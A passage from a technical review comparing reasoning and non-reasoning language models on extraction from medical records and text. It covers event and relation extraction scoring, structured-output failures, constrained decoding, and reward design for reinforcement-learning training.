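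Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be preferable when avoiding false positives is critical, and that their own pipeline is better for finding as many cases as possible. But R1 answered a different question from the other models. It had to judge whether the circumstance "contributed to the suicide incident" within the two weeks, whereas the single GPT-3.5 prompt was about whether it "occurred" in that time. A record may show that a man lost his job ten days before his death without anyone linking the two. A model asked about contribution can reasonably answer no, which lowers recall and may remove false positives.

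The size of this effect is hard to judge because every prompt also included a definition of the circumstance. For 13 of the 16 circumstances, the definition requires that the problem contributed to the death, so all the models received that condition. For the other three, which are alcohol problems, mental health problems and other substance abuse, the definition requires only that the person had the problem. If the wording matters, R1 should fall furthest behind on these three.

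| Circumstances | Recall, GPT-3.5 single prompt | Recall, R1 | Precision, GPT-3.5 single prompt | Precision, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 defined as contributing to the death | 80% | 68% | 68% | 96% |
| 3 defined only as present | 97% | 62% | 57% | 88% |

The recall gap is 12 points on the first group and 35 on the second, so the stricter question probably lowered R1's recall somewhat. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second group has just 79 positive records and its three circumstances are all health problems.

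The official coding rules do not show which wording is closer to the reference labels. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, which covers the 2022 NVDRS data, defines circumstances as events that precipitated, occurred during or otherwise contributed to the fatal injury. But it also instructs abstractors to code a circumstance if either report indicates that it was present, so they may code a problem that neither report links to the death.

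Non-reasoning models can also have high precision and low recall. BioBERT, which writes no reasoning trace, had 85% precision and 49% recall. Switching GPT-3.5 from the single prompt to the chain-of-thought prompt raised its precision from 65% to 75% and lowered its recall from 83% to 64%. The chain-of-thought prompt contained two conditions, mention and timing, and a model that must confirm both has more chances to answer no.

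The wording can't easily explain all of R1's advantage, though. R1 had slightly higher recall than GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought and a far lower false positive rate, 4% against 21%. A stricter criterion alone would have lowered both recall and the false positive rate. R1 must therefore have been better at telling positive records from negative ones, unless its wording matched the abstractors' practice better. Greater skill would not be surprising, since R1 is much newer and larger than BioBERT and about two years newer than GPT-3.5-turbo. The study did not test DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, so its results can't show whether the reasoning training helped. Running R1 with the "occurred" prompt and the others with the "contributed" prompt would show how much the wording matters.

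Because the sample is balanced, every precision figure is also far higher than it would be in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records mention a recent eviction, close to the 0.9% in the training data, and the error rates in the subset hold. R1 would find 67 of them and wrongly flag about 390 others, for a precision of 15%. GPT-3.5 with the single prompt would find 83 and wrongly flag about 4,350, for a precision of 2%. R1's low false positive rate matters much more on real records than on the test set, but abstractors using R1 would still have to read six or seven flagged records for each true case.

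### Cancer imaging reports

Three imaging studies gave the models within each study largely the same prompts, which avoids the biggest problem with the suicide study. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 German radiology reports, using a Swiss hospital's own computers. Three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) and two were not (Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B). Two human coders had independently read each report, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements.

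The first main task was to say whether each relevant part of the body had a metastasis. The humans got 98.4% right and the five models got 95.7% to 97.6%, with gpt-oss-120b the most accurate model. All five passed the study's test of being no more than 5 points worse than the humans. The test was easy to pass because 2,441 of the 2,634 items were negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would have scored 92.7%, less than a point short of passing.

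Precision and recall separate the models much better. The reported figures imply that gpt-oss-120b found about 144 of the 193 metastases with 15 false positives (91% precision, 75% recall), while Llama 3.3 found about 179 with 98 false positives (65% precision, 93% recall). Qwen3 also tended to miss metastases, and Mistral Small to report too many. QwQ had the best F1 of the five models, at 82.7%, but the humans reached 89.1%.

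This is better evidence that reasoning models answer yes less readily than the suicide study provides, though five models are a small sample and differ in more than their training. The two ordinary models also wrote out reasoning before they answered, so the comparison is between models trained to reason by RL and models prompted to do so. In an earlier test on a separate set of 100 reports, an initial free-text reasoning step helped every model except gpt-oss-120b, which worked best with a single prompt.

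The second main task was to classify how the cancer had responded to treatment, as a response, stable disease, progression or not applicable. (PET-CT scans had separate categories for complete and partial response.) The three reasoning models scored highest, with 78.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 73.7% for QwQ and 72.0% for Qwen3. Llama 3.3 scored 69.3% and Mistral Small 65.9%. The humans scored 86.0%, and no model came within the 5-point margin. The humans got 96.7% of progression cases right, while the best models got 77.4%.

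A third task was to choose the primary tumour from 28 categories, using the medical history in the report. gpt-oss-120b reached 94.0%, close to the humans' 95.2%, but QwQ and Qwen3 did poorly even after the researchers refined the prompts. Across all the tasks, gpt-oss-120b was the only model to come within 5 points of the humans. A model's results on one field in a report may therefore be a poor guide to its results on another.

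A human coder took about 120 seconds per report. Mistral Small took 11 seconds, Llama 3.3 took 33, gpt-oss-120b took 45, QwQ took 47 and Qwen3 took 63. The reasoning models took only 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as Llama 3.3, which is larger than QwQ and Qwen3 and was also writing out its reasoning.

On the two main tasks, senior oncologists later reviewed every case where gpt-oss-120b disagreed with the reference, without knowing which answer came from the model. They kept the original reference in 48 of 64 cases for metastases and 50 of 64 for treatment response. Under the revised reference, gpt-oss-120b came within the margin on treatment response too. But the oncologists did not review cases where the model and the reference agreed, so the review could correct reference errors that lowered the model's score but not those that raised it.

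### Prostate measurements and tumour codes

Di Palma, Darvizeh and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested five models on a task that mostly requires copying. The models read 250 Italian reports and filled in prostate size and volume, PSA density (PSA is a blood marker for prostate disease), and each lesion's score and location. One radiologist supplied the reference answers.

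Llama 3.3 70B averaged 98.0%, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 98.6%. Phi-4, a non-reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, scored 98.1%. These differences are tiny, and the scores are so high that reasoning could hardly improve them. The distilled model took a median of 15.7 seconds per report, compared with 9.5 for the original Llama and about 3 for Phi-4. Each report took three prompts, so the distilled model spent only about two seconds more per prompt than the original, and its reasoning traces were probably short.

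Some errors came from inferring details that the reports didn't state. Many reports list three measurements without saying which is length, width or depth, and the prompt told the models to leave these fields empty. Some models filled them in anyway. Others missed lesions or counted the same lesion twice because the report mentioned it in two places. The radiologist took a median of 43 seconds to fill in a form from scratch and 16 seconds to correct the distilled model's version.

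Assigning a diagnosis code takes more than copying. In the German tumour study from the first section, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, slow thinking runs on about 200 descriptions did not improve Qwen3's exact accuracy but slightly improved its partial accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if its first three characters are right. The traces sometimes led the model to the right group of codes but not to the right code within it. Fine-tuning on public code catalogues raised Qwen3-32B's exact accuracy on ICD-10, the standard diagnosis codes, from 12.6% to 42.9%. After fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models answered directly even with thinking turned on, probably because the training examples had an empty thinking block, which taught the models to skip the trace.

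Better reasoning could not have brought the scores near 100%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the descriptions and, after consulting specialists on the doubtful ones, concluded that only 70 contained enough information to determine the exact ICD-10 code. For example, "Renal tumour of the right kidney" does not say whether the tumour is malignant, and the code depends on that.

In the same study, the models also had to decide whether a text describes a tumour diagnosis at all, a simpler task that is close to checking whether a record states a given fact. They got 82% to 97% right before fine-tuning and about 99% after. Many of the remaining errors involved unusual abbreviations, which a model can't decode in its reasoning trace if it has never learned them.

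### Which record tasks gained from reasoning

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover the widest range of tasks in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*. They tested 24 open models, 18 of them reasoning models, on 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals. BI-RADS in the table is a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Three senior physicians rated the answers to the last two tasks from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

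| Task | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a basic text error | 32.1% | 43.5% | +11.4 |
| Identify non-standard terminology | 21.5% | 43.2% | +21.7 |
| Identify a conflict between findings and conclusion | 56.1% | 59.4% | +3.3 |
| Assign a BI-RADS category from one type of scan | 31.6% | 44.4% | +12.8 |
| Assign a BI-RADS category from several types | 51.0% | 65.0% | +14.0 |
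| Assess treatment response (rated 1–5) | 2.41 | 3.41 | +1.00 |
| Recommend follow-up (rated 1–5) | 4.41 | 4.27 | −0.13 |

Of the five tasks scored by accuracy, reasoning models gained least on cross-checking one part of a record against another, although that seems an obvious use for a trace. They gained most on terminology, where they had to recognise a departure from convention and classify it. The first three tasks test error detection only in a limited way, because every report in them contained exactly one known error. The scores therefore mostly reflect whether a model named the right type of error. They don't show how often a model would report errors in a correct report, which is the main worry for a tool that checks every report a hospital writes.

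Reasoning models had mixed results on tasks that compare records from two dates. They scored a full point higher than ordinary models when assessing treatment response from reports written before and after surgery or chemotherapy. Recommending follow-up also required comparing two examinations, but the reasoning models did no better there, perhaps because the ordinary models already scored 4.4 out of 5. Every question in the suicide study had a two-week window, so the study can't show whether R1 was particularly good with dates.

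The evidence that reasoning models do better is most consistent for tasks that require inference. They did better at assigning BI-RADS categories and at judging treatment response in both the breast and the Swiss reports. These tasks require the model to combine several findings into a judgement that the text may not state. *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* found that DeepSeek-R1 had a statistically significant advantage in the quality of its inferences about real forensic cases. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly extracted social factors that a record states outright, such as homelessness, and tests 25 NVDRS circumstances that require inference.

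But nearly all of these gains come from comparing different models. The reasoning models in the breast study were probably newer on average, and newer models did better. The mean score over all seven tasks rose from 0.45 for open models released up to July 2025 to 0.59 for those released in April 2026. Of the studies here, only the German coding study ran the same models with thinking on and off, and it found no gain in exact accuracy, even though the task requires inference. The Swiss team also compared runs of the same models, but its gain from free-text reasoning may partly come from using two steps instead of one, with the structured output produced last.

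A reasoning model can do better than other models even when the answer is very short. *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models* tested models on converting radiotherapy departments' names for organs into standard labels. DeepSeek-R1 got 97.6% to 100% of the unique names right at the three centres, compared with 85.1% to 90.8% for Llama 3.3. R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 was much smaller where the figures allow a comparison, with scores of 99.9% and 98.0% on the full set of names from one centre. Most of the lead over Llama may therefore come from R1's base model.

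### Missing facts and silent records

Newer models still miss many facts in long records. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) checked which facts from a reference answer appeared in each model's response to a question about a patient. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 78%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73% and GPT-5.4 at 72%. The lowest recall of any configuration was 28%.

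Precision was lower than recall, at 17% to 63%. In a sample of 50 questions, however, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in the responses, and most of the supposed errors were true details that the reference answer left out. The models' main failure was leaving out relevant facts. Checking that every listed fact has a source does not detect omissions, so a system that asks a model to list everything relevant needs a separate check for missing facts.

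A yes-or-no format gives the same answer when a record denies a fact and when it doesn't mention it, as with the note about falls in the first section. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) separates these cases by adding two "indeterminate" answers to yes and no, one for records that lack the evidence and one for records whose evidence is ambiguous. The table gives the F1 for each answer over 750 questions.

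| Model | Yes | No | Evidence lacking | Evidence ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

All four models do clearly worse when the record does not settle the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 77% of the records that lacked evidence, the most of any model in the table, but only 57% of its "evidence lacking" answers were correct. For the rest, the record either contained an answer or had ambiguous evidence.

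## Extracting entities, relations, events and structured records

An extracted record has more parts to check than a yes-or-no answer. Under strict matching, an entity is correct only if its words match the annotator's exactly and its type is right. For relations, *BCL* (2026), a study of prompting for extraction tasks, applies the usual rule that both entities and the relation type must be right. If a model gets each entity right 85% of the time and the relation type right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets about 65% of relations right (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90). A text may also contain several relations or none, so the model has to decide how many to return, and it has to write them in a format that software can read.

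### How a sensible answer scores zero

Event extraction has the most parts. The model must find the trigger (the word that signals an event), name the event type, then find the event's arguments, such as the people, places and times involved, and give each one a role. In the invented sentence "The retailer filed for bankruptcy in March," the arguments are the retailer and the time, March.

| Item | Annotator's answer | Model's answer | Strict score |
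|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | bankruptcy | filed for bankruptcy | wrong |
| Organisation | retailer | The retailer | wrong |
| Time | March | in March | wrong |

The model's answer has the right meaning, but strict matching gives it an F1 of 0, while lenient matching would give it full marks. Strict scoring is harsh here, but it is useful because a database that stores "retailer" and "The retailer" as different organisations will count the same one twice.

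When scoring filled records, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American". It also compares lists position by position, so the right items in the wrong order score zero.

### Event extraction and the effect of the prompt

Annotators' conventions about spans can matter more than the choice of model. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (Srivastava and Yao, 2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, with two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, on ACE05, a standard event extraction dataset. The study kept 10 of the dataset's 33 event types to limit the prompt's length. The starting prompt already contained human-written definitions of every event and role.

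They then improved the prompt automatically. The model being tested answers a batch of training texts, and a program picks out the wrong answers. An optimiser, which is either the same language model or another one, uses these errors to rewrite the instructions and definitions. A tree search repeats this several times and keeps the prompt that scores best on 100 development texts. The table gives the F1 for arguments with the correct role on 250 test texts. Each model's optimised prompt comes from the optimiser that did best on the development texts.

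| Model | Original prompt | Optimised prompt | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 30.6 | 27 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 36 |
| o1 | 15.4 | 37.9 | 526 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.0 | 43.8 | 211 |

With the original prompt, all four models scored poorly and were within three points of each other. Optimising the prompt added 17 to 28 points and helped R1 most. R1 then led GPT-4.5 by 7 points, while o1 led GPT-4.5 by about one. Srivastava and Yao compressed R1 to about 2.5 bits per parameter to run it on their own server, which may have lowered its scores.

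The optimised prompts contained rules like those behind the bankruptcy example, such as dropping articles and possessives and using the single most relevant word as the trigger. On the development texts, the best prompt raised R1's F1 from 39 to 57 for finding triggers and from 16 to 44 for arguments with roles. Much of the apparent extraction error probably came from R1 not knowing the annotators' conventions, the same problem that vague label names caused in classification.

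R1's larger gain suggests that reasoning helps a model apply such rules once it has them. This is consistent with DeepSeek's remark that reasoning traces helped R1 pick up format constraints. But the study compared different models and did not run R1 without its trace, so the gain may have other causes.

In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 678 questions, mostly in Chinese, covering 27 practical subtasks. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored higher than every DeepSeek model on six subtasks, including named entity recognition and event extraction, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters.

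This is weak evidence about extraction because each subtask has only about 25 questions. Qwen2.5-72B scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the reference. A model judge like this can accept a paraphrase, so its scores may differ greatly from strict F1. Qwen2.5-72B also has the same developer as QwQ, which may have raised QwQ's scores.

The study is more useful for judging how training like R1's affects extraction. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored between 80 and 85 on information extraction overall. Distillation from R1 lowered the extraction scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B but raised that of Llama 3.3 70B.

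### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off give little sign that thinking helps with short extraction tasks. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B fill in 14 fields about historical figures from the Chinese province of Hunan, such as name, date of birth, offices held and family relations. The model scored 71.7 out of 100 with thinking on and 73.6 with it off. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it scored 85.1 and 89.4, respectively.

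Hao and colleagues observed that the reasoning often introduced relations and properties missing from the source text, which they attribute to the model drawing on its own knowledge. They also saw repetitive output, but do not say how often either problem occurred.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set had only 30 samples and the score depends on how the fields are weighted. The score is a weighted average that uses exact matching for names and dates and similarity of meaning for items such as achievements. Hao and colleagues tried ten sets of weights and chose a set of random weights because it best separated the model's scores at different stages of fine-tuning. The training examples also went straight from the text to the finished record, which may have favoured running the model with thinking off. The two-point gap before fine-tuning is therefore the fairer comparison,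 but 30 samples are too few to establish it.

*Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (2026) reports a cleaner test on a far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which extracted relations from the same 110 German articles with thinking on and off. Its exact-match F1 was 0.3101 with thinking and 0.3096 without. The test used one run per mode, but the nearly equal scores make a large benefit from thinking unlikely.

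Both scores are low partly because the matching was exact. With thinking on, the same model reached an F1 of 0.635 on a different set of 74 articles, where the researchers judged each relation by its meaning against the source text. They had also changed the instructions, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

Thinking seems to help more when a record must combine facts from a whole document. Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Do not be greedy, Think Twice*, tested models on three such datasets. The first was MUC-4, a set of 1,700 news articles about conflicts, where the model fills in a template for each attack, kidnapping or similar event. The second was a version of MUC-4 in five more languages, and the third was BETTER, which has longer documents and more complex templates. With few exceptions, Qwen3-32B did better with thinking on than off, and the 70-billion-parameter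 model distilled from R1 did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from. The gap was widest on BETTER.

The two modes also differed in when the models had to start the record. Zubillaga and colleagues forced all the models to write valid records, but they let the reasoning models finish their traces first, while the other models had to start the record at once. The result therefore shows that some reasoning before a complicated record helps, but much shorter reasoning might have done as well.

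Scores were low even with reasoning. Qwen3 reached 14.7 on the multilingual dataset and 16.1 on BETTER, and GPT-5.5 reached 19.8 and 28.0. These runs used the most probable token at each step. When Zubillaga and colleagues sampled 64 records per document from Qwen3 and used the reference answers to choose the best, its scores rose to 35.3 and 36.7. The model can often write a much better record than its default one, but a user without reference answers needs another way to identify it.

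A simple majority vote works poorly, because two long records rarely match exactly and the most common answer may be an empty one. On BETTER, it lowered the distilled model's score from 14.8 to 10.5. Zubillaga and colleagues instead choose the record that agrees best with all the others, which is the record j with the highest

Σ F1( record j, record k ), summed over all the sampled records k.

This raised Qwen3's scores to 16.6 and 19.5, a modest gain for 64 times as many generated records.

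*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested whether thinking makes up for missing knowledge in entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to its entry in a knowledge base. On rare entities, thinking and non-thinking models did not differ significantly when they had to rely on memory. Thinking helped when the models could search for candidate entries. The thinking models searched 1.0 to 2.2 times per example, compared with 3.2 to 5.2 for the non-thinking models, and wrote about 1,500 tokens between searches.

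### Small models trained for the task

If labelled examples are available, fine-tuning a small model on them may work better than prompting a large one. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned models with 0.36 to 3 billion parameters to extract relations. Their best model under a billion parameters, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaged an F1 of 0.83 on general text such as news. With a minimal zero-shot prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.66.

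RoBERTa, an older type of model that chooses a label instead of generating text, also beat both large models after training on the same kind of data. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore credit the training on task examples rather than claiming that small models are inherently better. Fine-tuning teaches a model the annotators' conventions, which a minimal prompt leaves out. In the event extraction study, adding such conventions to the prompt more than doubled F1, so a better prompt might close much of the gap here too.

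The fine-tuned models had a larger lead on literary text, where they averaged 0.833 over two benchmarks against 0.578 for GPT-5.4. The widest margin came on a fiction dataset labelled by GPT-4o, so a high score there partly measures how well a model has learned to label as GPT-4o does. The lead was smaller on the benchmark with human labels, at 0.92 against 0.83.

### From the trace to a scored record

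Many extraction systems ask for JSON, a text format that represents a record as named fields inside braces. The prompt includes a schema listing the fields and the kind of value each can hold. With thinking on, the model must finish its reasoning trace before writing the record. Software then finds the JSON in the response, checks it against the schema and compares each field with the reference. An answer can fail at any of these steps, even if the model found the right facts.

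Most evaluations limit the number of output tokens, and if a reasoning model's trace reaches the limit, the model stops before it writes a record. Northen and Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond the greenwash*, which tests how models make environmental decisions. Their basic test allowed 16 tokens for choosing an option. With limits this tight, about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models contained no readable choice. The task was not extraction, but a token limit cuts off a trace in the same way on any task.

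How a study scores missing answers can change its conclusions. Suppose a model would have a precision and recall of 0.80, but the token limit cuts off 30% of its answers at random. If the scoring software treats each missing answer as an empty record, precision stays at 0.80 while recall falls to 0.56 and F1 to 0.66. Truncation can therefore make a model look cautious, with the same pattern of high precision and low recall that reasoning models showed on death records and cancer scans. Leaving out the missing answers can instead inflate the scores, because the remaining texts are probably easier. A study should report how many answers it could not read and how it scored them.

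A finished answer may still break the required format. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and found 1,126 failures in 3,997 attempts. In 60.5% of the failures, the model had wrapped the JSON in a code fence, the marks that make text display as code. Another 23.4% broke a length limit, and 0.8% put prose before the JSON. These shares mostly describe one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the failures. It failed in 66% of its attempts, compared with 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

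Removing the fence is easy, but it fixed only 48% of the fenced answers. Nearly all the rest had a field that was too long, which the original error message omitted because the software had stopped at the fence. A faithful answer can also break the schema. Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, so `888_7th_avenue`, which a model produced from a street address, failed.

Models fail more often on longer records. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and asked for records with 12 to 369 types of field. The models, since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They produced valid JSON in 107 of 210 attempts. Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty responses, 31 had a stray comma that strict software rejects, 9 stopped partway through the record and 22 exceeded limits on the input. GPT-5 and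 GPT-5.2 gave 36 of the empty responses. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the task was too complex for these models, but a hidden reasoning trace that used up the output limit would also leave the user with an empty response.

In valid records, 72.9% of fields passed. If invalid records count as failures, only 4.6% of all fields passed. Company financial reports dominate the second figure because their 369-field schema accounts for 84% of the fields and produced no valid records. Without those reports, the pass rate is 28.0%.

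A record can also be valid but leave fields empty. ExtractBench distinguishes omission, where the model leaves out a value that the reference has, from hallucination, where the model fills in a field that the reference leaves empty. The benchmark sets a matching rule for each field. An identifier such as an account number must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a language model decides whether two names, such as "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation", refer to the same thing.

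### Constrained decoding and the room to reason

Constrained decoding prevents many formatting errors by blocking tokens that would break the format. Software first converts the schema into a set of rules that determine which tokens can come next at each point in the record. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the software replaces it with

p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(u) · p(u),

where m is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and the sum covers all tokens u. Suppose the record so far is `{"fell": ` and the schema allows only *true* or *false*. If the model gives 50% to *unclear*, 30% to *true* and 20% to *false*, the software removes *unclear* and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The record will be valid, but it will probably say that the patient fell when the model's first choice was to say that the note was unclear. A schema that allows *unclear* avoids this.

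This method works on any model whose token probabilities the software can control, including R1, whose structured output DeepSeek described as weak. But if the rules apply from the first token, the model has to begin with an opening brace and can't write a reasoning trace. Any reasoning then has to fit inside the fields of the record.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) measured how much performance models lose when they have to reason and format at the same time. The models solved hard mathematics problems either in free text or inside a detailed JSON record, which the prompt requested but no software enforced.

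| Model | Free text | Inside JSON | Free text first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The last column comes from a separate set of runs, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. JSON barely lowered Sonnet 4.6's score, but Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points, largely because its longer answers hit the token limit. Truncation was not the only cause of such losses, since GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7% when Fan's prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, so most of its loss came from the format and not from the longer instructions. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku 4.5 and about 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

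On easy school problems, JSON output raised or lowered scores by at most four points. Copying a dose from a note is probably closer to those problems than to competition mathematics, so JSON may lower scores only slightly on such tasks. The document-level results suggest that it lowers them more when a model has to combine many facts before it can fill in the first field.

There are two ways to let a model reason freely and still get a valid record. Zubillaga and colleagues applied the format rules only after the reasoning trace ended. The other way is to make two calls, one in which the model reasons and answers freely, and a second in which it turns that response into a record with the schema enforced. In Northen and Wang's tests, two calls raised the share of readable answers to between 96% and 100% for every model that the token limits had affected. Scores hardly changed for models without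 long traces, which suggests that the second call did not distort the answers much.

The second call can copy a possibility that the first response considered and rejected, and it can't recover an answer that the first response never reached. In a later test of 11 open models, Northen and Wang still got readable choices from GLM-4.7-Flash on only 45% of items, from Qwen3.6-35B on 35% and from Qwen3.6-27B on 25%. They conclude that these models failed to commit to an option. However, the test limited output to 800 tokens, which may have been too few for models that write long traces.

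### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* turns reasoning off wherever the developer allows it. Singh and colleagues call extraction "closer to retrieval-plus-transpilation than to open-ended problem solving", since the answer is already in the text. They also wanted to measure extraction separately from the amount of compute and to match how companies usually run such systems. Three models, including one distilled from R1, could not turn reasoning off completely, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

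The benchmark did not test whether this reason for a design choice is right. Its 5,000 text questions come from a dataset built to require facts from more than one paragraph. In one example, the model has to find the nationalities of two film directors in separate paragraphs and decide whether they match, which takes a short inference as well as copying. The schema for this question includes a field for reasoning but lists it after the answer, so a model that fills in the fields in order will write its explanation too late to affect the answer.

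Records in a valid format often contained errors. GPT-5.4 wrote valid records for 99.9% of the text questions, but it got only 82.5% of the values right and 48.6% of the records completely right. The best of the 21 models, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. On meeting transcripts, the best score was 23.7%. Part of the shortfall comes from strict scoring, as in the "United States" example.

Singh and colleagues also tested constrained decoding on 115 meeting transcripts with three models. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid records from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

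On larger schemas, developers' constrained modes can do more harm. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 of their attempts with the modes offered by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the number of valid records fell from 107 to 77. Most of this net loss was due to what the software accepts, not how well the models write under constraints. Each developer's mode supports only some features of the schema language, and all three rejected the résumé schema before the models wrote anything. That schema had produced 26 valid records in ordinary prompting, where the schema is just text.

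Accuracy also changed on schemas that the modes accepted, rising in some cases and falling in others. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. On research papers, where long reference lists had caused it to fail without constraints, its pass rate rose from zero to 32.3%, and GPT-5.2's from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping track of a complex format may leave a model less capacity for the document's content, but they did not test this. On the 369-field schema, no model produced a valid record in either mode.

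## Training a model for extraction by reinforcement learning

Training lets a model practise the annotators' conventions, which a prompt can only describe. Extraction suits RL because annotators have written the correct record, often called the gold answer, so software can score the model's output against it.

Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out another advantage of RL in *R1-RE*, which is that it can use F1, the metric researchers will later report, as the reward. SFT raises the probability of the gold record token by token, which is only a proxy for F1. F1 also gives partial credit, so sixteen attempts to list every drug, dose and symptom in a discharge letter will rarely all earn the same reward. If they did, GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

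### ReasoningNER's reward, worked through

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, trained models to find the names in a text and give each a type, such as person or organisation. Their method, ReasoningNER, gives each answer the reward

R = 10 × F1 + 1 × S,

where F1 uses strict span matching, and S is 1 if the answer has the right format and only permitted types, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a text has four gold entities and the model writes four answers, all in a valid format.

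| Answer | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8.50 | +1.96 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 7.67 | +1.13 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 9.00 | +2.46 |
| D (empty list) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −5.54 |

ReasoningNER computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, here 6.54. DeepSeek also divided by the standard deviation. The update favours A, which is fuller but has one mistake, over B, which is more cautious and has none. B still becomes more probable in this group because the empty list lowers the mean. If the group contained only A and B, the mean would be 8.08 and the advantages would be 0.42 for A and −0.42 for B, so the update would make B less probable.

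The same preference holds more generally. If an answer lists N items, T of them right, and the gold record has G items, then F1 = 2T / (N + G). Adding one more item, with probability q of being right, raises the expected F1 whenever

q > T / (N + G) = F1 / 2.

At an F1 of 0.75, listing an item raises the expected score if the item has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. At an F1 of 0.27, the threshold is about 14%, so a weak model can gain the most from guessing.

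The weights of 10 and 1 make a valid format worth 0.1 of F1 but do not affect this trade between recall and precision. An answer with all four entities and a fifth of a forbidden type would earn 8.89, more than A, despite breaking the schema. To favour precision, the reward needs a different measure, such as F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. Under F0.5, an item would need a 60% chance of being correct to be worth adding to answer A, up from 37.5% under F1.

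Small changes to the formula also matter. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract findings from chest X-ray reports, using a reward based on the simple average of precision and recall. A and B both score 0.75 under this rule, so training doesn't favor either.

### Listing too much or too little

Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a model to extract events with a reward for F1 and format. Its F1 averaged only 27.4 over seven datasets, and its most common error was listing too many items. They then added rewards for quoting the source text exactly, covering all the events, keeping spans short and not exceeding the gold count, which together raised F1 to 30.8. Each version they tried produced 2,086 to 3,917 fewer surplus arguments but missed 430 to 2,422 more of the correct ones.

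A model can also fail in the opposite way, by returning an empty list. In ReasoningNER, an empty list earns 1 point for its format alone. This is small compared with 10 × F1, but GRPO would still reinforce the empty list if every other answer in the group were unreadable and earned nothing. Yu and colleagues prevented this by giving an empty answer no format credit when the report contains findings. Dropping the format reward altogether is not a good alternative, because doing so sharply reduced the share of correct JSON in *RL-Struct* (2025).

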